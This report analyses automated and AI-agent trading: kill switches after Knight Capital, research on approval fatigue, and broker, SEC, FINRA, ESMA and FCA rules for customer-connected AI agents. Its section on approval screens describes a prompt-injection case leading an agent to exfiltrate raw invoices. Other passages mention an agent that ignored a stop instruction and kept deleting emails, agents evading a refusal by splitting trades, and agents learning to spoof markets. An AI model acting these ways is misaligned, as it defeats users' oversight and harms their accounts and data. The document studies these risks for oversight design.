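After the orders stopped, Knight still held the shares it had bought and owed the shares it had sold. The two sides were almost equal in value, which gave it some protection against a move in the whole market but much less against its own effect on prices. Heavy buying tends to push a stock's price up and heavy selling tends to push it down, so Knight could lose on both sides when prices returned to normal. Its loss was about 7% of the two sides' combined value of $6.65 billion.

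Stopping a trading program can also create a new risk. Suppose a firm hedges $10 million of shares by selling $10 million of futures on the same shares, so that a gain on one roughly cancels a loss on the other. Its program begins to close both positions, selling the shares first. If someone stops the program after it has sold $6 million of shares, the firm is left with $4 million of shares against the $10 million of futures it sold, and a 5% rise in the market would cost it $300,000. If the program had finished or never started, the rise would have cost the firm almost nothing.

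Some unexecuted orders protect the customer. Suppose the saver has a stop-loss order to sell 80 units if the price falls to $95, and the firm cancels every order in its systems because of an unrelated fault. If the price falls to $85 before anyone restores the order, the saver receives $800 less than from a sale at $95. The firm could avoid this by cancelling only the faulty program's orders, provided it has the records that Article 12 requires.

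A sudden stop can also affect other traders. If one firm has placed most of the buy orders for a thinly traded fund and withdraws them all at once, sellers are left with few buyers and the price may drop. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. ESMA therefore suggested "adequate and gradual procedures" for using a kill switch, although the firm must still be able to withdraw all its orders immediately.

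These risks are a reason to plan how to stop a program, but they seldom justify letting a faulty one keep running. Stopping Knight's router at any point that morning would have left the firm with unwanted shares, but far fewer at 9:35 than at 10:15.

### Limits, automatic triggers and rehearsals

Position limits can reduce the unhedged position that remains when a program is stopped. In the hedging example, the firm could have the program alternate between selling shares and buying back futures, so that the two sides never differ by more than $1 million. If the program were stopped at the worst moment and the market moved 5%, the firm would then lose about $50,000 instead of $300,000. The program would trade more slowly, and the firm might pay more in fees.

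Automatic triggers can stop trading while people are still working out what is wrong. If Knight's unwanted positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the $2 million account limit in less than a second and reached about $12 million in five seconds, the time RTS 6 allows for an alert. Almost any automatic stop tied to that account would have been faster than a person. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies, triggered when profits or losses went beyond set limits. The SEC also suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, a check that did not depend on losses.

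An automatic trigger can stop a properly working program by mistake. A loss limit is most likely to do this in a volatile market, when an unfinished hedge is most expensive. A firm can reduce this risk by blocking only orders that would increase a position. That rule alone would not have been enough for Knight, because its router did not register that the customers' orders were complete. Another system would have had to track the positions and block the orders.

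Someone must also decide when to restart a stopped system. After a repeated execution throttle disables a system, a designated employee must turn it back on, which gives the firm a chance to find the cause first.

Written and rehearsed procedures help when the cause is unclear. RTS 6 requires firms to have a policy on using the kill switch, trained staff, and alternative ways to manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown. Firms must review and test these arrangements every year. Knight had a warning ten months before its failure, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data left over from a disaster recovery exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but did not consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

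RTS 6 does not prescribe a scenario for the yearly test, so a firm might only cancel a few orders in a test system. A more demanding test would start with half-finished trades and a position growing for no known reason. Staff would have to decide whether to disconnect before finding the fault, and then close out the position through another route.

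## What a human's approval of each trade changes

A kill switch works only after a program has sent its orders. Under the saver's second setting, the program waits for a person, whom Mills calls the approver, to approve each order. This is meant to leave the decision with that person.

### The argument from approval

The argument that approval achieves this has three premises:

- The person sees what the program proposes.
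- The person understands the proposal and its likely effects.
- The person can refuse it, and then the trade does not happen.

By this argument, if all three hold, the person makes the decision and the program has only advised. An adviser who phones a client with an idea and waits for a yes is in the same position, and nobody would say that adviser has discretion.

A saver who can read, understand and refuse a trade may still tap "approve" while thinking about something else. These abilities give the saver an opportunity to decide, but they don't guarantee that the saver uses it. Researchers have recently begun to measure how people behave when a program asks them for approval.

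### Two answers from ESMA

Approval matters a great deal for client protection because, under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Copy Trading* (2023), a service is not portfolio management if the client acts before each transaction. The UK's FCA supports the 2012 ESMA answer on which the briefing builds in *Copy trading*.

In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA said that trading still counts as algorithmic when a trader authorises the orders, whether one at a time or several at once, because the software has still set at least one of each order's terms.

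The first answer protects the client, and the second protects the market. If a program offers shares of a fund at $10 when they are worth $100, the order does the same harm whether or not a trader clicked "approve". Savers can accept a risk to their own money, but not on behalf of everyone else who trades the fund.

The answers therefore do not conflict, and one order can be both the saver's own decision and algorithmic trading. The market rules would still work if traders never read a prompt, because testing, pre-trade controls and the kill switch remain compulsory. The client rules, however, depend on the saver's approval, so a saver who approves without reading loses the protection a manager would provide and gains very little control.

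### Do people look?

Most of the evidence comes from software development, where AI agents already ask for approval many times a day. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts.

That figure alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful user would approve them too. In a more informative controlled test, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one prompt partway through with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

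The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing most prompts with automatic review, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly people review. Low stakes could explain a low rate, but they explain the decline less easily. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, although the testers who clicked fastest may also have reached 50 prompts soonest.

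Many users stop approving individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interpreted this as a change from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. In text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic adds that manual approval is the default, so some users may be changing a setting they never wanted.

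Intervening afterwards works better for code than for trading. A developer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but a saver who stops a program after a sale has to buy the units back at the new price to undo it.

Frequent users also report approving prompts without careful review. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. A broker could not tell from fifty approvals in a row whether a saver had agreed with any of the trades.

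### Do people understand what they approve?

An approval prompt can describe an action accurately but omit what makes it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt doesn't reveal the problem.

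The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
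| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The one-sentence summary may not have helped further, because the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The better screens also roughly doubled the time each decision took, and reviewers refused a few more legitimate requests. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

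The saver could face the same problem. Suppose the saver tells the program to keep at least half of the $20,000 in shares, and the program then asks for approval of five sales, one at a time, each of 25 units for $2,500. Each request looks reasonable, but the fifth sale leaves only $7,500 in shares. To reveal this, the prompt would need to show more than the sale itself, for example by adding "this leaves 37.5% of your account in shares, and you asked for at least 50%".

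Some approval prompts do not show what action the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Because the study covered only reported problems, it cannot show how often review prevented damage. A trading prompt that says "Rebalance to model portfolio B" has the same defect, because the saver approves whatever trades the model requires without seeing them.

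### Can people refuse, and do they decide?

People often refuse requests that overreach when the requests are few and in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. About a third of them bought the lounge pass.

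Requiring approval stopped most of the actions that would otherwise have gone ahead, a much better result than in the coding test. But the participants saw only 18 prompts, and none of the money was real.

Another group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This group did worse, blocking 97 of 245 overreach actions (about 40%). Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. The groups were not perfectly comparable, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, but the result is a reason not to treat "ask me first" as a safe default.

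A refusal also has to stop the program from making the trade. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. An instruction to the agent is weaker than a control that holds the order until the saver approves it. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the related problem that an agent may find another way to do what the user denied. If the saver refuses a sale of 80 units, a program might propose two sales of 40, and a busy saver might approve both.

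The best financial evidence suggests that people partly follow a program's advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a cautious AI-generated portfolio and could revise the original choice.

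Of the 400 participants, 81% made changes. Among those who did, 95% moved towards the AI's portfolio, and on average they made about half of the suggested adjustment. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two AI portfolios showed up in the final choices. Participants who received the aggressive portfolio ended up with more risk and a higher expected return, but no detectable improvement in return relative to risk. A short explanation of the advice did not detectably change how far people followed it.

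These savers kept much of their own judgement, which supports the argument from approval. But they had chosen a portfolio before they saw the advice, and they could adjust every figure afterwards. An approval prompt usually presents the program's figures first and asks for a yes or no. The experiment did not compare the two designs, but a saver with no prior view seems likely to follow the program more closely.

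### FINRA's position on human validation

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that AI agents may act "without human validation and approval" and may exceed the authority their users meant to give them. It suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop" to check what an agent does, and how to track and limit the agent's actions. For generative AI more broadly, it suggests that monitoring may include human review of outputs, with regular checks for errors or bias.

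FINRA does not say that a person must approve every trade. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later article by FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Ruppert, describes agents that devise trading strategies and execute them "with varying levels of human oversight", but it created no new requirements. In *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper interprets FINRA's report as expecting at least some human oversight, modified quality control testing, or both. On that interpretation, a firm that tested its program well might need fewer approvals. A broker with discretion would still have to follow Rule 3260.

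### Sampling, thresholds and active input

One response to careless approval is to review fewer trades more carefully. If the program generated 200,000 orders in a morning, a reviewer who spent 16 seconds on each would need about 900 hours. Checking 300 randomly chosen orders would take less than an hour and a half. If 1% of all orders are faulty, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

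The reviewer still has to recognise the fault. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of faulty orders, as in Anthropic's test, the chance of finding one in the sample would fall to about a third. If they caught 76%, the rate that Hossain and colleagues measured with their best screen, the chance would be about 90%. At 33 seconds an order, the work would still take less than three hours. Sampling can therefore find a fault that affects many accounts in little time, but it does not protect a saver whose order nobody checked. The client would also not decide on each trade, so in the EU the service would be portfolio management.

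A firm could instead ask for approval only above a threshold, for example $1,000. The $960 rebalancing sale would then need no approval, and eight such sales would move $7,680, almost as much as the original $8,000 proposal. The firm would therefore also need to keep a running total of trades, like the one ESMA expects for child orders. The EU classification would also change, because the client would no longer act before each transaction.

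Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. In Yan's experiment, a third group saw only the 10 actions that an AI model had singled out, including all 7 cases of overreach. They approved 46.1% of the overreach, while participants who saw all 18 actions approved 40.3%. The experiment simulated only one day, so it could not show whether fewer prompts would prevent fatigue over months of real use.

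Trade size may also be the wrong trigger for a confirmation prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. A saver can undo an $8,000 switch between two widely traded funds the next day, at the cost of any price change and fees. Confirmation may matter more for a $500 option that expires next week.

The third response is to make approval require some effort. ESMA recommends this for soft blocks, and Citigroup's unread warnings show why. Retyping the program's own figures adds little, because the saver can copy them without thinking, so it would be more useful to ask for something the program has not supplied. Before showing its proposal, the program could ask how much the saver needs next year. A saver who answers "$15,000" has remembered the house deposit, and the program can then compare every trade with that figure.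 The idea comes from the pension experiment, in which people formed a view before they saw the advice, though Choi and colleagues did not test whether the order made a difference.

People may also pay more attention when asked to approve an overall plan than when asked to approve each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts, though some of the plan rejections probably reflect taste more than caution. The EU test can therefore give an awkward result. A service remains portfolio management if a saver considers a three-month plan and approves it in one go, because that is only bulk approval, but not if the saver taps "yes" to each trade without reading it.

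## Who is responsible when a customer connects an outside AI agent

The rules on advice, discretion and suitability assume that a firm offers the program to its customers. In 2026 some American brokers began letting customers connect an AI agent from another company, so one firm may hold a customer's account while another supplies the program that trades in it.

### The products of 2026

Robinhood, an American broker with about 27.7 million customers, opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May. According to its launch announcement (Robinhood, 2026), the customer opens a separate account for the agent, which can trade only with the money in that account. The customer connects the agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use other companies' services. The customer gets an alert after every trade, can follow the agent's activity in the app, and can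 disconnect it with one tap.

The separate account limits how much money the agent can lose, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the balances, holdings, account numbers and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

At launch, Robinhood's approval controls were weaker for agents' trades than for their card purchases. Customers could require manual approval for every purchase on a credit card for agents, which Robinhood launched the same day. For trades, it promised only that agents would show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate". The comparison site Finder reported after September that Robinhood was still introducing trade approvals for outside agents and that some customers did not have them. Without them, a customer who wants to approve each trade has to rely on the agent to ask.

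Other firms made different choices, as Miczulski, in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, describes.

| Product | Start in 2026 | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Public's Agents | 31 March | The customer approves an agent before it goes live |
| Robinhood's Agentic Trading | 27 May | Separate account, alerts and disconnection |
| Coinbase for Agents, for crypto-assets | 11 June | The customer limits trade size and spending |
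| SoFi's Composer | Late June | The program follows rules that the customer sets and can test on past data |

Public and SoFi keep the AI inside their own apps, according to Finder, while the broker Webull, like Robinhood, lets customers connect their own agents. Agents connected to Webull can also trade futures.

By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts at Robinhood, equal to about 0.25% of its customer base, The Information reported. By late September more than 150,000 customers had one. Finder later put the number at about 200,000 and their total trades at more than $1.6 billion. That is still a small amount, roughly $8,000 per customer. An executive told The Information that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research, while others set agents against each other to compare results.

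### Robinhood's position

Robinhood treats an outside agent as the customer's own tool. It says in its disclosures that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". The customer assumes all risk for the agent's orders and must check that the agent is working as intended. Robinhood classes the account as self-directed and tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours".

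The same disclosures describe a product that automates investment decisions and may place orders without the customer's input on each one. These statements are consistent only if choosing and instructing an agent counts as making every decision the agent makes. But under the discretion tests, a saver who gives a human manager a mandate has not made the manager's decisions.

Robinhood also offers to help with disputes by comparing what the customer asked the agent to do with what the agent actually did. Investigating a complaint is different from monitoring, but the offer suggests that Robinhood expects to have at least some of the evidence it would need for monitoring.

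### Testing the argument for the broker

Robinhood's disclosures support an argument with three premises:

- The customer chose the agent.
- The broker recommended nothing.
- A broker owes best-interest duties only when it makes a recommendation.

If all three are true, the broker owes no best-interest duty for the agent's trades.

#### Did the customer choose the agent?

A saver who connects their existing AI assistant to Robinhood has clearly chosen that assistant. Robinhood lists compatible products, including Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, and explains how to connect them, but listing compatible software is different from suggesting that anyone buy a particular investment.

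The premise became much weaker on 29 September, when Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers create inside its own app. The customer names the agent, picks a model from several AI companies and sets a strategy and limits. Robinhood connects everything and supplies the trading tools, and each trade requires approval by default. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which would let an agent carry out a standing instruction around the clock. With these agents, the customer chooses among options that Robinhood has set.

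Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the web page advertising its new agents, still carries the old disclaimer about third-party agents. The page also mentions third-party agents, so Robinhood may intend the disclaimer only for them. Finder took it to cover Robinhood's own agents too. If it does, Robinhood is disclaiming supervision of a service it designed.

#### Did the broker recommend anything?

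When an outside agent proposes a trade, the suggestion comes from the AI company's model and the customer's instructions. Robinhood provides data and accepts the order, much as it would if the customer's brother had suggested the trade. Under FINRA's test, a customer would have little reason to see the suggestion as the broker's call to action.

Robinhood's advertising comes a little closer to making a recommendation. One of its examples is an investor who believes in AI or semiconductors and has an agent build and regularly rebalance a portfolio of such shares. An example addressed to the public is unlikely to be a recommendation. A message urging a particular customer to move savings into an agentic account would be riskier, because Regulation Best Interest also covers recommendations of investment strategies and types of account.

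The premise is hardest to defend for the in-app agents. A Robinhood agent that reviews the saver's portfolio and proposes selling 80 units of the share fund closely resembles the personalised tools that NASD Regulation in 2001 counted as making recommendations. Robinhood could reply that another company built the model and that the customer wrote the instructions. But a customer could reasonably take a message in Robinhood's app as coming from Robinhood.

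If the customer turns approvals off, the agent has discretion. Robinhood would argue that the customer holds that discretion and uses the agent as a tool. The SEC could answer that a broker whose own service picks the trades has unlimited discretion and must register as an adviser for that account. The SEC's exception for trading within specific parameters might cover an agent that follows a 60/40 rule the customer wrote, but it would be much less likely to cover one told to look for opportunities overnight.

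#### Do best-interest duties need a recommendation?

In the United States they do, so the third premise is correct. The argument therefore succeeds for a truly outside agent, and Regulation Best Interest does not apply to its trades. But this conclusion is narrower than Robinhood's disclaimer, because a broker has many duties that do not depend on a recommendation.

### The duties that remain

The table shows what triggers some of an American broker's main duties and whether they apply to a customer's outside agent.

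| Duty | Trigger | With an outside agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation Best Interest | The broker makes a recommendation | Does not apply to the agent's trades |
| Written authority and order reviews under Rule 3260 | The broker or its staff have discretion | Probably does not apply |
| Pre-trade controls under Rule 15c3-5 | The broker has or provides market access | Apply |
| Best execution, meaning reasonable efforts to get the customer a good price | The broker handles a customer's order | Applies |
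| Keeping records of orders | The broker handles a customer's order | Applies |
| Protecting customer data | The broker holds the data | Applies to the broker's systems, but not to the AI company's |
| Supervision | The broker carries on its business | Applies, but how closely the broker must watch agents is unclear |

A customer cannot give up these protections by accepting Robinhood's terms, because the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act or its rules. The customer can still accept the risk that an investment falls in value, as every self-directed investor does.

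The remaining duties catch gross errors but not poor judgement. Suppose the saver puts $5,000 in an agentic account. If the agent tries to buy $800,000 of a fund, the broker's checks should reject the order. But if the agent uses the whole balance to buy a thinly traded fund each morning and sells it each afternoon, and the buying price is always 0.2% above the selling price, the account loses $10 on the first day. After 250 trading days it has lost almost $2,000, even if the fund's price has not moved. The account could cover each order, and each was ordinary in size and price, so there was no reason for pre-trade controls to block it.

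A broker that recommended those trades would have broken the rule against excessive trading, and an adviser that made them would have breached its fiduciary duty. With an outside agent, the broker may even have earned money from them. The Information reported that Robinhood gets most of its revenue from customers' trading. Robinhood charges no commission on shares but receives payments from the trading firms and exchanges it sends orders to. Agents' orders might earn it less than human orders if agents react to news too quickly for those firms to profit, or more if the agents' strategies are easy to predict.

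Robinhood also offers an automated investing service, which a registered adviser in the same group runs for a percentage fee. The service had more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion in assets by late April. A saver can therefore use the same app to choose between an adviser with a fiduciary duty and an outside AI agent that comes with a disclaimer, though both may hold the same two funds.

### When the developer might be an adviser or a broker

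If the broker owes no duty to choose good trades, the company that built the agent might. In a LexBlog article, lawyers at Husch Blackwell say the first question is whether an autonomous system that recommends or makes trades gives investment advice under the Investment Advisers Act. If it does, the adviser could be the developer, the platform that deploys the system or the firm that licenses it to users. The lawyers expect the SEC may decide this case by case through enforcement, which could mean years of litigation.

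The older cases suggest different answers for different developers:

- **A company that sells a trading agent.** It designs the strategy, charges a subscription and sends orders to the customer's broker. This is very close to the newsletters that traded for their readers, whose publishers the SEC generally considers advisers.
- **A company that sells a general-purpose assistant.** Its defence that it only provides a general tool is weaker for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent also carries out its choices in one person's account. It would be weaker still if the company advertised its assistant for trading.
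- **A saver who runs a downloaded model at home.** The model's developer never sees the account and receives nothing for the advice. It is hard to call anyone but the saver responsible for the trades.

A developer is less likely to be a broker. Under the SEC's guide, charging a flat subscription and having no access to the customer's money weigh against registration. Charging a fee for each trade, or taking a share of the broker's revenue from it, would weigh in favor. The Husch Blackwell lawyers consider the question especially difficult when a firm builds the path that software uses to send orders to the market. SEC staff issued a statement in April 2026 on broker registration for certain user interfaces, and the agency's chairman has since suggested further work on the broker definition, though he was discussing blockchain-based markets.

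Responsibility is also unclear when an agent breaks a rule that depends on intent. In futures markets, American law forbids spoofing, which means placing an order intending to cancel it before it trades. An agent might discover on its own that placing and withdrawing orders moves prices in its favour, even if neither the customer nor the developer wanted it to trade this way. The CFTC has held firms responsible for their algorithms, and in December 2024 its staff reminded firms that existing requirements apply to AI. According to the Husch Blackwell lawyers, the staff did not address whose intent counts when an autonomous system makes the choice.

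### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026, less than a month after Robinhood's launch, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee raised many of these problems in a letter to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), contained 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July. It has seven signatures, and the press release *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026) names an eighth supporter, Brittany Pettersen.

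The members wanted to know whether the SEC had consulted brokers and AI companies, or given any of them formal approval or guidance, before agentic trading began. They asked whether it had required or recommended safeguards such as limits on funding and order size, approval procedures and transaction logs. On responsibility, they asked:

- whether a customer's use of an outside agent alters, limits or removes any of the broker's duties;
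- when an agent or its developer must register as a broker, dealer or adviser;
- whether agents, or the people who provide them, must act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts of interest;
- whether the SEC has enough legal authority, or Congress needs to act.

Other questions concerned the market as a whole, because many agents that learn from similar data may make the same trades at the same time. The members also asked about agents that act on invented facts or on instructions someone has hidden in material they read (prompt injection).

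They urged the SEC to revisit its withdrawn 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics. A revived version would fit Robinhood's in-app agents well, because the 2023 proposal would have applied to technology that brokers and advisers use with investors. It would fit outside agents poorly, since a broker could argue that the customer was using the technology.

The SEC had not publicly replied to the letter by 13 August, two weeks after the deadline, according to *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026). It appears not to have done so by early December either. As the blog points out, the SEC was not obliged to answer, and agencies often reply to members of the minority party late, privately or not at all. The SEC's silence is therefore weak evidence of its views.

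Atkins had already given his general view in a May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. Speaking for himself and not for the whole Commission, he acknowledged that opaque models make decisions harder to understand and that errors in widely used tools could spread quickly. But he argued that the SEC's principles do not change with technology, and that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and must tell investors how they use them. He said the SEC would not dictate which models firms use, because rules tied to today's technology would become outdated.

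Atkins's principle works well for an agent that a broker builds into its own app. Robinhood deploys Robinhood Agents, so under this principle it is responsible for their outcomes, regardless of its disclaimer. An outside agent is a harder case, elmerdata.ai argues, because the broker provides the account, the developer supplies the AI and the customer connects the two. If the customer is considered to have deployed the agent, the principle makes no firm responsible.

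FINRA has been more specific about the dangers but not about who is responsible. It warned in its 2026 oversight report that general-purpose agents often lack the knowledge for complex financial tasks, and that badly designed reward functions, the scores an AI system learns to maximise, could lead to decisions that harm investors, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. In December FINRA again drew attention to AI agents and called on brokers to tighten their controls on AI, as Almazora (2026) reported in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

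### Outside algorithms in the European Union

ESMA's February 2026 briefing states that an investment firm that buys or outsources a trading algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. The firm must understand and control the algorithm, and its contract with the supplier must give it the information it needs to prove compliance.

The rule would cover an EU broker that offered in-app agents running on another company's model. ESMA expects the broker to control those agents, so the broker could not excuse itself to its supervisor by saying that it does not control or audit them. An agent that the customer brings is different, because the broker has neither bought nor outsourced anything.

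ESMA also considers cases where one party's algorithm generates an order and another party executes it. The executing firm counts as engaging in algorithmic trading and must ensure compliance with RTS 6. If only one of the parties is an investment firm, that firm is responsible. ESMA's example is an algorithm from a non-EU company with no EU authorisation.

Read literally, this covers the saver's agent, because the agent sets the order's terms and the broker, the only investment firm involved, executes the order. An EU broker that allowed outside agents would then have to ensure that algorithms it had never seen met the testing rules. It could hardly do this for every assistant its customers might connect, so it might have to allow only agents it had tested or refuse them all.

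There is a good case for a narrower reading. ESMA wrote of "another market participant", gave the example of two firms, and did not mention retail customers. It also told firms to divide the operational work by contract, which suits a chain of professional businesses better than a saver with a chatbot subscription. National authorities could therefore reach different conclusions.

The rules on direct electronic access are less likely to apply. A firm that provides such access must ensure that its clients comply with MiFID II and the trading venue's rules, and if the client is not an investment firm, the provider alone is responsible. But under EU law, a client has direct electronic access only if it can control the exact fraction of a second at which its order enters the market. A retail app does not normally allow this, even with an agent connected, because the broker's own systems decide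 when and where to send the order.

The broker must still guard against erroneous orders, whether a person or a program sends them. EU and American rules therefore have much the same effect on the outer limits of an order. They differ on the algorithm itself, because no American rule requires a broker to test a program that its customer has connected.

### The United Kingdom and the edge of the perimeter

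The third premise of the broker's argument does not hold in the UK, because the FCA's Consumer Duty applies whether or not a firm has recommended anything. The duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Products must meet customers' needs and offer fair value, and firms must help customers understand the products and support those who use them.

A British broker that allowed outside agents would therefore have to consider which customers the service suits, whether they understand what they have authorised, and whether its safeguards prevent foreseeable harm. These duties would not make the broker liable for every bad trade, but it might have to act if its own records showed an agent steadily draining a customer's account through daily trading, as in the $5,000 example.

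The Consumer Duty becomes harder to apply as agents do more. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) found that one consent at the start may not be enough when an agent keeps acting, and that customers may suffer losses before they notice anything wrong.

A second British rule, the Senior Managers Regime, makes named senior people accountable for their part of a firm's business and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. No firm that contributed to the review wanted to change this model. Mills concluded that it works well while people make the decisions, but may work less well when they only approve or observe what AI does, because it is harder to tell who was responsible for a result. Firms asked for guidance on what counts as reasonable steps.

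A senior manager at a broker cannot control a model that belongs to someone else, but can set the conditions for connecting it. Reasonable steps might include requiring a separate account, capping order sizes, requiring approval by default, and ensuring that staff can disconnect an agent that misbehaves.

None of this binds the agent's supplier unless the supplier is inside the regulatory perimeter. The Mills review found that general-purpose AI tools increasingly influence financial decisions without clearly carrying out regulated activities. About 26% of UK adults in the review's research trusted such tools for financial advice, though few realised that formal routes to redress would not apply. Authorised firms complained that they cannot offer similarly personal help without taking on much heavier duties.

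The regulatory gap is more serious for an agent than for a chatbot. The FCA's view that chatbot users do not receive regulated advice does not settle how the rules apply when the same system also places orders. Arranging deals and managing investments are regulated activities too, and an agent that trades without asking the customer is more like an investment manager than an adviser. The company behind a general-purpose agent could still argue that it does not carry on either activity "by way of business", the test for whether a firm needs authorisation.

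Mills proposed that the FCA review this boundary and examine how the business test and the rules on arranging and financial promotions apply to AI tools. The FCA could then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the perimeter, or leave things as they are. Mills also suggested using the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. This would suit AI companies for which the regulated activity is a very small part of what they do.

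Uncertainty about liability affects how brokers design their services. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* explains that Mills expected a firm unsure who would pay for an outside agent's mistake to insist on its own confirmation from the customer at every step. Robinhood dealt with the same uncertainty by assigning the risk to the customer, which let the agent trade without asking. A British broker would struggle to reconcile that with the Consumer Duty if customers did not understand the risk they had accepted.

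Mills published the report on 6 July 2026 and wanted the perimeter review finished within three to six months, by early January 2027 at the latest. A&O Shearman expected the FCA to carry out the review, leave the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged, and explain further how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA also planned to publish examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI before the end of 2026.

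## Permission stages for AI agents, drawn from the trading rules

A broker that admits AI agents could grant each one authority in stages, much as trading firms launch a new algorithm under small limits and raise them as results come in. Each stage would define what the agent may do and the conditions for entering and leaving that stage.

### Five roles for the person

Mills sorted AI systems by the role left to the person: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) had proposed the same five roles a year earlier in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which Mills cites. Such scales are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea equipment, and mentions similar levels for self-driving cars.

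The names can be confusing because some scales use them for the AI instead of the person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale in which the AI is the consultant and helps only when a person asks. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent does most of the work.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, separately from what it can do. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator is highly autonomous, while one that asks for feedback before using its many tools is less autonomous even though it can do more. A very capable model can therefore stay at a low stage, and a high benchmark score is not in itself a reason to move it up.

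The table matches each role to the legal categories for a firm that offers the saver a program.

| Person's role | What the program does | Likely legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Explains what a bond fund is | Information |
| Collaborator | Compares mixes of shares and bonds that the saver adjusts | Information or generic advice, until it suggests particular funds to this saver |
| Consultant | Proposes selling 80 units of the share fund | Recommendation, with a duty of suitability |
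| Approver | Prepares both orders and waits | Recommendation and order handling, if the saver approves every order |
| Observer | Trades without asking | Discretion, unless the saver set every trigger |

In the EU, the last two rows also count as algorithmic trading.

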